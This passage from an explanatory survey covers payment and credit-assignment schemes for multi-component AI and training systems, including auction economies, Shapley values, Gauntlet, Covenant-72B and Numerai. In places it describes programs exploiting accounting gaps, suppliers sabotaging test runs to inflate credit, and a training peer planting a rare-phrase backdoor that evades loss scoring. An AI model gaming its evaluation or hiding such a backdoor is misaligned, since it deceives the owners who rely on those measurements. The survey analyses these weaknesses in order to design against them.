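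Under these rules, payments between agents cancel out, so the agents as a group can gain only from the outside reward. Agents that accept bad trades run out of money. Baum and Durdanovic argue that if agents accept only profitable trades, a newcomer can earn money only by raising what the whole system collects.

The main test of the Hayek machine was Blocks World, a puzzle with four stacks of colored blocks. The system has to copy the leftmost stack onto the next one, moving one block at a time, and then declare that it is done. It receives a reward equal to the height of the stack, but only if the copy is correct. With a built-in function that counts correctly placed blocks, the Hayek machine solved 100-block problems almost every time, and its best run solved nearly 90% of 200-block problems. On each of these problems, hundreds of agents acted in turn, with a single reward at the end. A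 neural network with the same function reached 8 blocks, on an easier version of the puzzle. Without the function, the Hayek machine still reached about 50 blocks, and the network reached 4. The function clearly helped a lot, but it doesn't explain the gap between the methods.

Baum and Durdanovic then tested the effect of breaking their rules. When they let in outside money, for example by giving new agents capital that no other agent had paid for, the agents lived off that money and cooperation on the puzzles disappeared. The same thing happened more than once when a bug in the code created money. When the tax took too much money out, the economy collapsed into essentially random programs. To break property rights, they chose each auction's winner at random, with chances proportional to the bids. These runs never solved problems of more than six blocks, even with the built-in function.

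Some of the collapse under the lottery may be unrelated to property rights, because the lottery also keeps putting worse programs in charge. If the best bidder has an 85% chance of winning each draw, it wins 20 draws in a row only about 4% of the time. The money leaks are better evidence for Baum's theory, though he and Durdanovic report them without figures. Randomly generated programs with no aims of their own ended up exploiting a flaw in the accounts because those that did so survived.

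The method had limited success on harder puzzles. In Rush Hour, a commercial puzzle about freeing a blocked car, a typical run could solve about five of the 40 full puzzles at any one time, and the best run could solve nine. One recorded solution took five auctions, with winning bids of 6.7, 7.4, 9.2, 13.7 and 13.9 and a reward of 13. The agents that made the opening moves profited, but the agent that finished the puzzle lost about 0.7 because it had slightly overestimated the reward. It made money on other puzzles. On Rubik's cube, progress stopped after a few days because further improvement required longer code than random mutation could find.

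### Second-price auctions at every step

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, replaced Baum's auctions with second-price ones, which let them prove that an economy of self-interested bidders would settle on the best behavior for the whole. None of the earlier work had proved this. Each of their components can take one fixed action, such as moving left, and learns only how much to bid for the right to take it.

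Suppose each component's value for acting is the total reward the system can still collect if that component acts now and everyone acts optimally afterward. Honest bidding is then a dominant strategy, and the highest honest bid selects the best action. But nobody knows these values at the start, so Chang and colleagues define a component's value as its immediate reward plus the winning bid at the next step. This value depends on how others bid later, so honest bidding is still an equilibrium but no longer a dominant strategy. In tasks with a fixed maximum length, it is also the only equilibrium left after repeatedly removing strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse.

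Second-price auctions also create money. If the two highest bids are 90 and 60, the previous winner receives 90 while the new winner pays 60. The new winner could bid 900 and still pay 60, and earlier components would then compete to produce a state with an inflated price. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. To prevent it, they include at least two copies of every component. The copies value each state equally, so in the honest equilibrium the two highest bids are the same and the auction creates no money.

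The copies also remove some bad equilibria. Suppose acting is worth 1 to one component, which bids 100, and 2 to another, which bids 0. The weaker component wins and pays nothing. The better one could win only by paying 100 for something worth 2, so neither has a reason to change its bid. A copy of the weaker component makes the bid of 100 risky, because the copy may also bid high and the winner would then pay more than acting is worth to it. A copy of the better component doesn't help while the bid of 100 stands.

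In experiments, the components with copies learned to bid closest to their true values. In one test, a row of six positions with a reward only at the far end, the systems without copies failed to find the best policy, and adding copies was not always enough. Bids had a random element, so two copies rarely bid the same amount and the gap between receipts and payments returned. The system that learned fastest passed on only the second-highest bid, which guaranteed that money was conserved. The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but learning reached it reliably only with this adjustment.

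An owner can make two copies of a program compete by training each only on its own profits. A supplier that owned both copies would have no reason to let them bid each other up.

### Prices that travel backward

All of these systems pass one job along a single line of components. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a wider market, in which components trade many goods and each owns only part of the state. In such a market, a component will pay up to the value of the extra output that an input lets it produce, and this limit in turn determines what its suppliers will pay for their own inputs. Suppose one more page of documents lets S produce 2 more units of output, which sell for 3 each. S will pay up to 6 for the page. If one more second of computing lets R find another half a page to sell to S, R will pay up to 3 for the second.

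This is the chain rule of calculus, which backpropagation also uses. Grassi's planner computed such prices centrally from a known objective. In the wider market, each component could compute its own part from local information, as long as the trading network stays fixed, production varies smoothly and output prices are stable enough to estimate. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume a procedure for finding the equilibrium prices, though they acknowledge that finding them is often computationally intractable. The recursion also has to start from what the final user will pay. If users overvalue a confident wrong answer, that error affects every price upstream.

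### Programs that have to keep their promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) use an auction for a different purpose, to define rational choice for an agent that cannot compute everything relevant to its decision. Such an agent might have to choose between a guaranteed payoff of 0.6 and a bet that pays the value of a remote binary digit of π. The digit is fixed, but computing it is infeasible.

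The agent faces a sequence of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. For each decision, programs called hypotheses recommend an option and promise a reward, which can't exceed their wealth. The agent follows the hypothesis with the highest promise. That hypothesis pays the amount it promised and receives the reward the option earns, so if it promises 0.9 and the option earns 0.5, it loses 0.4. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round. The total allowance per round shrinks toward zero, but each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, so even one that has failed often will eventually be able to afford another test.

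Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if its estimates don't exceed its rewards on average in the long run, and if it sufficiently tests any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate. Sufficient testing means that the total amount by which rewards fall short of the hypothesis's promises grows without limit. They prove that their auction produces such an agent, using only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses. If an option can be efficiently shown to guarantee a certain reward, the agent's average reward will be at least that high in the long run. A similar result covers rewards that only look random to a reasoner with limited computing power. An agent that repeatedly faces choices like the one about π therefore learns to take the guaranteed 0.6.

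This is the most encouraging result here for using untrusted programs, because the collection can include programs that promise anything. With one of the suggested allowance schedules, total promises can exceed total rewards by at most about 24 over a million rounds. But the guarantee concerns long-run averages. The agent considers only the current round's reward, and it can't lose more than 1 in any round. If a system can do something irreversible in one step, making the responsible program poorer afterward gives the owner little protection.

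### Economy of Minds

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Hayek machine with language models. All agents run the same frozen model but have different prompts. One prompt tells an agent when to wake up, and another tells it what to do. Each agent also has its own wealth and a fixed bid. At each step, the highest bidder among the awake agents acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first agent to act pays the house, and the last collects the reward for the task.

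Agents pay rent at intervals, and the system deletes those that run out of money. It creates new ones in two ways. In what Qi and colleagues call exploitation, it makes a small change to a rich agent's prompt. In exploration, it rewrites the prompt of a failed or poor agent, usually to correct whatever went wrong.

The novice rule sets a new agent's bid the first time it wakes up, by adding a small increment to the highest competing bid. The agent is then certain to win once, and its bid never changes. Suppose the best existing agent bids 10, and winning brings in 12 on average. A newcomer that bids 10.1 earns 1.9 per win and may grow rich enough to have offspring, which bid slightly more. This continues until the bids are close to 12, since an agent that bids 12.1 loses money and eventually goes bankrupt. Qi and colleagues prove that the surviving bids end up within one increment of the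 true value, provided that the same situation keeps recurring, its payoffs are stable, and mutation has some chance of producing a nearly optimal agent. In their tests, these frozen bids worked better than bids written by the language model, one constant bid for everyone, or bids proportional to wealth. This fits Baum's experience that adjustable bids can produce speculative bubbles.

Their accounting looks less strict than Baum's, because each new agent starts with some wealth and the published algorithm shows no deduction from a parent. Baum and Durdanovic found that outside money of this kind destroyed cooperation. If an agent goes bankrupt during a task, the system deletes it, restores the other agents' wealth and runs the task again. This probably limits the damage, because the survivors can't keep what a bankrupt newcomer paid them in that task.

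Qi and colleagues tested the system on five kinds of task. In most of them they compared a population of deliberately limited agents with a single "complete" agent that had full access to the tools or could write answers of any length. For testing, they froze the population and switched off all payments, leaving the auction only to choose who acts. Their headline numbers mix averages with best runs, which the table separates for four of the tasks:

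| Task | Before training | Economy, mean | Economy, best run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH), Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9%, complete agent |
| Financial research | 45.0% | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0%, complete agent; 50.0%, self-improving agents |
| Scientific research | not reported | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% mean and 5.0% best, self-improving agents |
| Data-transfer cost (lower is better) | 1,035 | 673 | 657 | 930, evolutionary coding agent |

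The mathematics result is the most likely to mislead, because the rise from 15.9% to 57.0% compares the starting average with the best run. The mean after training was 43.9%. That is a large improvement for agents limited to about 128 tokens (a short paragraph) per turn, but it is below the 51.9% scored by one unrestricted agent. With another model, Gemma-2-9B, the score rose from 4.2% to 45.1%, against 44.3% for the unrestricted agent, but Qi and colleagues give no separate mean. The scores for both unrestricted agents are officially reported figures and did not come from the same test runs.

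The finance and science tests had only 20 questions each, so one question is worth 5 points. In finance, the economy beat the self-improving agents by an average of half a question, and its best result in science was about four correct answers against one. Its finance average was also higher than the 50.0% scored by a debate among several limited agents.

In the fifth task, agents searched for efficient ways to run 24 neural-network operations on a chip. The measure was energy used multiplied by time taken, so lower is better. The economy averaged 39.3, a single complete agent with the same model averaged 43.1, and DOSA, a specialized search method without a language model, averaged 80.2. The single agent therefore achieved about nine-tenths of the economy's improvement over DOSA.

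The data-transfer result looks strongest. Over three attempts, the economy reached an average cost 28% below that of OpenEvolve, the evolutionary coding agent. The best of 30 attempts by a team that did not evolve reached a cost of 999, barely better than the starting program. However, the economy's agents kept improving the same program from one episode to the next, which may explain part of their advantage over that team.

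Qi and colleagues removed parts of the economy one at a time in the finance task to see which mattered. The mean fell from 52.5% to 26.0% without exploration and to 33.5% without exploitation. Without the auction it fell only to 48.0%, a drop of about one question. In mathematics, multiplying the rent by ten or changing the size of the rewards lowered the mean by 2 to 5 points. Most of the benefit in finance seems to come from rewriting and replacing prompts. The payments still matter because wealth guides that process, but these tests don't show whether an ordinary score for each agent would have guided it just as well.

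The records of individual runs are better evidence that the agents learned to divide the work. In the scientific research run, an early success took ten steps, with a verifier repeatedly checking an executor's derivations. The executor's descendants gradually acquired prompts with instructions to count equations against unknowns and substitute results back into the original equations. A later problem took only three steps, because the verifier and the literature agent each judged that it wasn't needed. In the finance task, Qi and colleagues added an agent with access to all four tools to see whether it would take over. The number of such agents grew briefly, then fell back to one, while the specialists continued to multiply.

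*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John 2026), from the Kempner Institute, which took part in the research, reports that the populations had only 10 to 17 agents. The team plans to compare them, on equal budgets, with a stronger model and with a single model given more computing time. Until those comparisons are done, it is unclear whether an owner with a fixed budget should build an economy or buy a better model.

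### What the owner supplies

These experiments show that payments between components can pass credit back along a long chain and coordinate individually weak parts. This supports the premise that a system can measure contributions without rerunning every job with a part missing. Qi and colleagues prove that, in a workflow without loops, a component's payment matches its marginal contribution in the order in which the components acted, up to a baseline. But the proof assumes that each bid correctly prices all the work still to come.

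The total reward always came from outside the economy. In Blocks World, a few lines of code could check whether two stacks matched, and in the data-transfer task, a simulator calculated the cost. The economy was only used to determine which programs deserved the reward. The owner of a tax service would also have to determine whether the work deserved a reward at all.

The components also could not evade the rules by refusing to pay rent, transferring money privately or returning under a new name after bankruptcy. Qi and colleagues added some restrictions by hand, such as allowing only certain agents to submit the final result, and could rewind the accounts when an agent failed. Baum's money leaks suggest how much these systems depend on having rules without gaps. Programs exploited the gaps in his rules without any intent to cheat, and a supplier with engineers and a profit motive would presumably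 find them faster.

Finally, every component belonged to the system's owner. Qi and colleagues prove that "malicious" agents eventually go bankrupt, but they define a malicious agent as one whose bids exceed the value it brings in, measured in rewards and later bids. This definition covers an agent that overcharges for bad work. A checker that catches every mistake in the tax answers but also sends the customers' records to a competitor would not meet it, and would still earn its rewards, pay its rent and have offspring.

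## Measuring what each component contributed

In these economies of programs, the bids divided a reward that the owner had already measured. An owner who buys from outside suppliers can't count on honest bids and has to measure each component's contribution more directly, usually by comparing results with and without it. For R, S and C, these differences, called marginal contributions, add up to more than the value of the batch. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide the value into shares that add up to exactly the total.

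### The Shapley value

Suppose the three components join the system one at a time, and each gets credit for the increase in value when it arrives. The credit depends on the order. If S joins first and C second, C adds 10, but if C joins last, it adds 30. A component's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

| Order of joining | R | S | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, S, C | 0 | 70 | 30 |
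| R, C, S | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| S, R, C | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| S, C, R | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| C, R, S | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C, S, R | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 21.7 | 66.7 | 11.7 |
| Marginal contribution | 50 | 100 | 30 |

Each order's credits total 100, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. R's average is well below its marginal contribution because in half of the orders it is added before S, when there are no answers to improve.

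With *n* components, and *v*(*T*) for the value of a set *T*, the Shapley value of component *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

The sum covers every set *T* that leaves out *i*, and |*T*| is the number of components in the set. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *T* arrive before *i*. Only two sets contribute to R's value. S alone comes before R in one order out of six, and R then adds 30. S and C both come before R in two orders out of six, and R then adds 50. So R's value is 30/6 + 50/3, or 21.7.

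Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the whole. (For payment rules like VCG, the word has a different meaning.)
- Symmetry: two components that add the same amount to every set get the same share.
- Dummy: a component that adds the same amount to every set, namely what it is worth alone, gets that amount.
- Linearity: if the value is the sum of two parts, such as income from private customers and from firms, each share is the sum of the shares in the two parts.

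Marginal contributions satisfy the last three and fail only the first.

### Why a fair division can reward the wrong behavior

The axioms describe how to split a given total and place no condition on how the split affects what the components do. Suppose C's supplier could spend 5 more on computing to raise the value of the full batch from 100 to 112, with no effect on smaller sets. The owner and the suppliers together would gain 7. But C arrives last in only a third of the orders, so its Shapley value would rise by 4 and the supplier would lose 1. Paying C its marginal contribution would give it the whole 12. Members of Holmstrom's teams also put in too little effort because each receives only part of the gain it produces.

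Measuring contributions also gives suppliers something new to manipulate. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies firms that train a model together without sharing their data. To value each firm's data, a server retrains the model on many subsets of the data. The firms take part in this retraining, and nobody can easily check what data they use. The real model is already finished by then, so a firm can distort the retraining without damaging that model.

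In the tax example, suppose one supplier provides both R and C, whose Shapley values total about 33.3. In test runs without C, the supplier makes R return useless documents. In test runs without R, it makes C approve everything. The owner now measures R and S together at 40 instead of 70, and S and C together at 40 instead of 50. The supplier's share rises to 40, and S's falls from 66.7 to 60. If the owner pays marginal contributions instead, the supplier's total rises from 80 to 120, because R and C now each appear to add 60. The full system still produces batches worth 100, so customers notice no change.

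In experiments, Zheng and colleagues raised an attacker's Shapley value by up to 210% and its marginal contribution by up to four orders of magnitude. The second increase is presumably so large because one client's data often adds almost nothing to everyone else's, so its marginal contribution under truthful reporting is close to zero. The attack works against every linear measure in common use. As a remedy, they propose Truth-Shapley and prove that it is the only measure that satisfies their fairness axioms and makes truthful reporting a client's best strategy.

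An owner who runs the tests in-house has a simpler defense, which is to send R the same kind of request whether or not C will check the answers. R's supplier then can't recognize the test runs, so it would have to sabotage paid work as well.

### What it costs to measure

The formula has a term for every set of components, and each new component doubles the number of sets. Three components form 8 sets and 20 form about a million. The 256 participants that a Bittensor subnet can hold form about 10⁷⁷. For each set, somebody has to rerun the system, or even retrain a model, without the other components.

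With three components, this is practical. Sets without S are worth nothing, so the owner needs to try only S alone, S with C, and R with S. Trying each once in every 100 batches would lose 60 + 50 + 30 = 140 of the 10,000 that 100 full batches bring in. If the value of a batch varied a lot, the owner would need more trials.

For larger systems, Shapley values have to be estimated. The simplest method, permutation sampling, draws orders at random and averages what each component adds. C's credit varies between 0 and 30 from order to order, so 100 random orders would estimate its Shapley value of 11.7 with a typical error of 1.3. Halving that error takes four times as many orders.

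Other methods extract more information from each trial. Kernel SHAP tries some of the sets and gives each component a score, chosen so that the scores of a set's members add up as closely as possible to the set's value. If it tried every set, with suitable weights, these scores would be exactly the Shapley values. Leverage SHAP does the same with a better choice of sets. *PolySHAP* (2026) introduces a method that also fits interactions between components, and reports more accurate estimates than Kernel SHAP or permutation sampling.

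In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) train a small model on the trials to predict the value of any set. They compute that model's Shapley values exactly, then estimate a correction from the gaps between its predictions and the observed values. This works because a set's true value is the prediction plus the gap, and the linearity axiom allows the Shapley values of the two parts to be added. In tests on eight datasets, their method's error was up to 11 times lower than that of permutation sampling and up to 3.4 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP.

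These tests used 10 to 640 trials per component, and the version based on decision trees did worse than Kernel SHAP with few trials. At 10 trials each, 256 components would need 2,560 runs of the whole system. Researchers mostly use these methods on the inputs to a prediction model, where that many runs is practical because each takes a fraction of a second, but it is a lot when each run is a batch of tax returns.

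Developers of language-model teams often use simpler methods than the full Shapley calculation. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) starts from the Shapley value but treats the full calculation as intractable and instead removes one agent at a time. Each worker agent gets credit for the team's reward minus the reward of the same run with that agent masked out. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar method, C3, which applies the idea to single messages, replaying a fixed continuation of the conversation to see how the result changes.

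Removing one agent at a time measures each agent's marginal contribution, so in the tax example C would get 30, more than twice its Shapley value. This may not matter much if the credit only guides training, where the numbers mainly need to point in the right direction. But an owner who pays cash based on these numbers would overpay, as with VCG.

### Gauntlet's loss score

Contributions are easier to measure in model training than in tax advice because training has a quick numerical test. The test is the loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts a piece of text, and the goal of training is to lower it. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, which pays strangers on Bittensor to train a shared language model. In each round, every participant, or peer, trains its own copy of the model on some text and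 uploads a compressed list of proposed changes to the model's parameters. A validator scores the proposals and picks the peers whose proposals will be combined. All peers then apply the combined update and start the next round from the same model.

The main score is

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ stands for the current parameters, Δ for the peer's proposal, D for a random sample of training text and L for the loss. The step size β is smaller than the one used in the actual update, because a single proposal is noisier than an average of several. A proposal that lowers the loss from 3.000 to 2.996 scores 0.004, and one that raises the loss gets a negative score.

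The validator can evaluate a proposal without retraining the model. It applies the proposal, runs the model on a small amount of text and compares the model's scores before and after. But this measures what the proposal adds to the current model on its own, whereas its marginal contribution is the difference between the full update with and without it. If two peers upload the same proposal, both get full credit, even though the second adds little or nothing. If the owner of the tax service scored components this way, R and C would earn nothing, because neither is worth anything without S.

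Crediting duplicates in full encourages copying. All peers can see the uploads, so a peer can copy another's proposal and post it before the round closes. A peer can also register several times and upload the same work under each name. Gauntlet therefore assigns each peer its own portion of text in every round. The validator computes the loss score twice, once on the assigned text and once on random text, because a proposal should help most on the text its author trained on.

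A running average of the results, μ, counts +1 when the assigned text shows the larger improvement and −1 when the random text does. If an honest peer does better on its assigned text in 80% of tests, its μ will settle around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copier never trained on its own assigned text, so it does better on that text only about half the time and its μ stays near 0. Gauntlet multiplies a peer's rating by μ, so a copied proposal earns very little even if it is excellent. But the test doesn't measure the size of the difference, so a peer that added a little training of its own to a copied proposal would probably pass more often than chance.

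### From scores to pay

Because loss tests require running the model, the validator can test only a few peers in each round. It puts a larger group through checks that need less computation, which test whether a peer uploaded on time and in the right format, and whether its copy of the model is up to date. For the last check, peers send two numbers from each block of parameters. The validator uses them to estimate how many update steps separate the peer's copy from its own, and the peer fails if the estimate is more than three. Every failed round multiplies the peer's μ by 0.75, so four failures in a row cut it by about two thirds.

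Loss scores also fluctuate widely between rounds, even for a peer that changes nothing. Lidin and colleagues found that peers' rankings within a round were much more consistent. They use OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, to turn many rankings of small groups into one running rating for each peer. The validator multiplies this rating by μ, subtracts the lowest result in the group and squares the difference, which favors one strong peer over several weak ones. Pay is proportional to the squared value, subject to Bittensor's Yuma Consensus.

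The same ranking decides whose work enters the model. The proposals of the top 15 peers count equally, and everyone else's count for nothing.

A peer's pay therefore depends on its standing among the other peers, and only indirectly on how much it lowered the loss. Unlike VCG, this keeps total pay within a fixed budget, but a peer no longer receives exactly the value it adds to the system.

Lidin and colleagues checked the rating in a simulation with three peers. A peer that processed 800,000 tokens of text per round clearly outranked one that processed the default 400,000, and a peer that paused for three rounds and then carried on with its outdated copy soon fell behind. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

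In the live run, anyone could join without approval, and the network trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model for 20,000 rounds. Validators could run the loss tests on only 5 peers per round, so a peer in the top 15 might go several rounds without one, though it always received the fast checks. On three standard tests, the model scored within a point of one trained conventionally for the same number of steps: 51.0 against 51.0 on HellaSwag, 71.4 against 71.9 on PIQA and 59.2 against 58.9 on ARC-Easy.

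In the first half of the live run, the loss fell faster than in the conventional run. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that the incentives worked and peers processed more data than the default script specified. That seems plausible, but it makes the comparison less favorable to the live run. The conventional model used 120 billion tokens, while the live run used between 100 and 200 billion, and nobody could measure the exact amount. The two models are about equal per step, but not necessarily per unit of computing.

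### Harm that the score misses

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge two ways to damage the model. The first is a single very bad proposal from a peer whose rating has not yet had time to fall, such as changes so large that they outweigh everyone else's. Gauntlet limits this by scaling all proposals to the same overall size before it combines them, and by keeping only the direction of each change in the combined update. In their experience, this greatly reduced the effect of bad peers and did not slow training.

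The second, for which they offer no specific remedy, is malicious behavior that the scores don't detect. The loss score is an average over ordinary text, so it would hardly change if a peer trained the model to respond in a particular way to one rare phrase. The peer could keep earning normally. Scaling wouldn't help either, since the harmful proposal wouldn't have to be unusually large.

Gauntlet also depends on a shared reference copy of the model. An earlier version let the peers' models drift apart somewhat, so the validators couldn't tell whether a proposal scored badly because it was poor or because its author had started from a different model. In the current version, the validator with the most stake publishes the reference copy and the list of top peers. Lidin and colleagues say they chose this design for simplicity and that a later version could decentralize it.

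### Covenant-72B

Before leaving Bittensor, much the same team, by then named Covenant AI, used Gauntlet to train a model 60 times larger. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training this 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, again with open participation. Anyone could join without permission, but the team expected each peer to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which rules out most volunteers.

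At least 70 different peers contributed over the run. In an average round, 24.4 peers submitted proposals and 16.9 of the proposals entered the model, below the limit of 20. The validator must therefore have rejected some proposals for reasons other than lack of room, such as low quality or suspected copying. The peers computed for 20 minutes per round and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results over ordinary internet connections, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time.

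Lidin and colleagues compare the model with two that companies or research groups trained in data centers:

| Test (% correct) | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
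| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |

Covenant-72B compares most favorably on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Across all seven tests, it beats LLaMA-2-70B on two and loses on five, though it was trained on only about half as much text. As Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison is not controlled, because the models also differ in their data and training methods. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and newer models of this size trained in data centers are far better. The result therefore shows that strangers can together train a large, usable model that is roughly as capable as a good open model from a few years earlier.

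The run is weaker evidence that Gauntlet measured contributions accurately. Nobody trained the same model with the same peers and a cruder score, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the measurement and how much from peers who would have done the work for any reasonable payment. The team also intervened when progress stalled late in the run, lowering the rate at which the model absorbed new updates. The last stage, which turned the model into a chat assistant, was done by the team outside the network.

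### Paying miners who hold different layers

Every Gauntlet peer needs enough hardware for the whole model. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes another Bittensor project, from the company Macrocosmos, that splits the model into layers and gives each miner only one slice. Text passes through one miner in each layer, the last miner computes the loss, and corrections travel back the same way. This lets people with smaller machines take part, but it makes contributions much harder to separate because a miner's slice, like the retriever or the checker, is useless on its own.

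The first release paid miners for work, so no one had to estimate what the model would have been like without a given miner. A miner earned a fixed amount for each backward pass, the step in which it calculates how its parameters should change. Validators picked miners without telling them, reran part of their work and compared the results. But a validator can only rerun work that follows a fixed procedure, so the miners, unlike Gauntlet's peers, aren't free to improve the training method. Under the live scoring rules, described in Macrocosmos' *Scoring rewards and kicking*, a miner competes for a share of all the validation scores in a training run.

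Quinque and colleagues also propose a way to measure contributions called CLASP, which they left out of the first release. A coordinator sends each piece of text through a random path of miners, one from each layer, and records the path and the final loss. It then averages the loss for each miner over all the text that miner handled. A miner that corrupts its output will have an unusually high average.

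Their toy model has five layers with five miners in each and a normal loss of 4.5, which rises by 10% when a malicious miner is on the path. Suppose one of the 25 miners is malicious. Its average loss is 4.95, which makes it easy to spot. Honest miners in other layers share a path with it a fifth of the time, so they average 4.59. Honest miners in its own layer never do, since each path uses only one miner per layer, so they average 4.50.

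Quinque and colleagues observed this effect in their simulation and consider it useful because it makes the outlier stand out more. It looks awkward as a basis for pay, because honest miners would score better for having a saboteur in their own layer and worse for having one elsewhere, even if their work were the same. The averages also can't be used to divide pay between layers, because every piece of text needs all five layers and so no path shows what the loss would be without one of them.

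CLASP also assumes that miners in different layers don't coordinate and that nobody tampers with the loss figures, even though miners in the last layer compute them. To protect the figures, Quinque and colleagues suggest spot checks, or having those miners submit enough of their output for validators to recompute the loss. They have tested CLASP only on simulated random numbers, not on a real model.

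*SENTINEL* (2026) takes a more direct approach to the same kind of training, placing verifiers between the layers to check what each layer passes on. Across more than 75 kinds of attack, the verifiers caught the more damaging ones more reliably and missed some that did little damage. The method assumes that the owner can trust the verifiers.

### Numerai's changing measures

The hedge fund Numerai has paid strangers for measured contributions for years, and it has changed the measure several times. Participants submit predictions about thousands of stocks and stake the fund's token, NMR, on them. Good predictions increase the stake, and bad ones destroy part of it. Numerai averages the predictions, weighted by stake, into its Meta Model, which a program called the optimizer turns into a portfolio.

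The most obvious way to score a prediction is by its correlation with the stocks' later performance. But Numerai's own benchmark models do well on this score, so a participant could earn money for repeating what the fund already knew. Numerai therefore introduced Meta Model Contribution (MMC). According to Numerai's *MMC(2)*, the first version removed each participant from the Meta Model in turn and measured how much worse the Meta Model became. The second version removed the part of a prediction that the Meta Model already contained and scored the rest.

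Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* gives the current calculation, which works the same way. Up to a scale factor, a prediction's MMC is its correlation with the outcome, minus the product of its correlation with the Meta Model and the Meta Model's correlation with the outcome. Suppose the Meta Model's correlation with the outcome is 0.03. A prediction that is just as accurate but correlates 0.9 with the Meta Model gets 0.03 − 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.003. A less accurate prediction, which correlates 0.02 with the outcome and only 0.2 with the Meta Model, gets 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.014. The less accurate prediction contributes more than four times as much to the fund because it adds more information that the Meta Model lacks.

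This also equals the rate at which the Meta Model would improve if the participant's stake grew slightly. It measures the marginal contribution of a little more stake rather than of the whole component. Numerai can calculate it for every participant with a single formula, without rebuilding the Meta Model thousands of times.

In 2022 Numerai replaced MMC with True Contribution, which measured a prediction's effect on the portfolio's return. The optimizer limits certain risks, so some predictions that looked valuable in the Meta Model never affected the portfolio. Under MMC, participants could still earn large sums for them. Numerai's *True Contribution Details* describes a first attempt that again left out one participant at a time. The scores depended heavily on how much a participant had staked, were about zero for anyone with a tiny stake, and varied with the stocks the fund already held.

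In the final version, Numerai calculated how the return would change if a participant's stake grew slightly, which required differentiating through the whole optimizer. To make the scores more robust, Numerai repeated this 100 times, each time ignoring a random half of the stakes, and averaged the results. This resembles the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that gives equal weight to every set of other components. Repeated estimates correlated at 99.5%.

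True Contribution came closest to what the fund wanted, but Numerai abandoned it after less than two years. Numerai's *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only* explains that participants couldn't see how the measure worked or calculate it themselves. It also depended on the size of the company's two funds and on the optimizer's settings, which differed between the funds and changed from time to time, so Numerai would have had to alter the measure constantly to keep it "true".

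The payment rules had a separate flaw. Accurate measurement did little good because participants could choose which score to stake on, and many with large stakes chose plain correlation. Some of them persistently hurt the fund and still made money. The average stake earned 30.65% over a year in which the fund did poorly. One participant calculated that 33 of the 50 largest stakes belonged to below-average performers, who together controlled 48.7% of the Meta Model.

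Participants also objected to MMC. Some expected people to retrain their models every round to supply whatever the Meta Model currently lacked. Others feared that the Meta Model would swing back and forth if nothing rewarded plain accuracy. From January 2024, Numerai required everyone to stake on the same combination of accuracy and MMC, calculated as half the correlation score plus twice the MMC. Numerai explained that MMC was more stable than True Contribution, that participants could calculate it on their own computers, and that the fund's performance had been most stable when it paid for MMC.

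Numerai then moved many of the optimizer's requirements into the target, its definition of a good outcome, so that a simple score would capture more of what the fund needed. Numerai's *New Target for Payouts and Data V5.2* announced a new target for January 2026, the first since 2023. That same month, Numerai raised the multipliers to 0.75 for correlation and 2.25 for MMC. According to Numerai's *Scoring*, rounds since November 6, 2026 use another new target, remove the part of each prediction that reflects known risks before scoring it, and follow the stocks for 60 trading days.

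A sister tournament, Signals, in which participants bring their own data, went through similar changes. Some predictions there did well because of small stocks that a large fund can't buy in useful amounts. Numerai's *Introducing Alpha*, from 2025, warned that an incomplete score could even lead people with excellent predictions to make them worse for the fund. The new score, Alpha, accounted for risk and ease of trading. Numerai (2026) replaced it about a year later and also began to reduce pay for predictions that change too quickly to trade on, halving it at a weekly change of 20%.

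Numerai reports that the Meta Model continues to beat the company's internal benchmark models and that the fund now manages about $700 million. The comparison is the company's own and appears in an announcement about buying back its token, but it suggests that paying for contribution brings in something the fund couldn't produce alone. Numerai has an advantage over the owner of a tax service because stock returns become public within months, so the fund and its participants can agree on what happened even when they disagree about the formula.

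## Paying the evaluators when no one knows the true score

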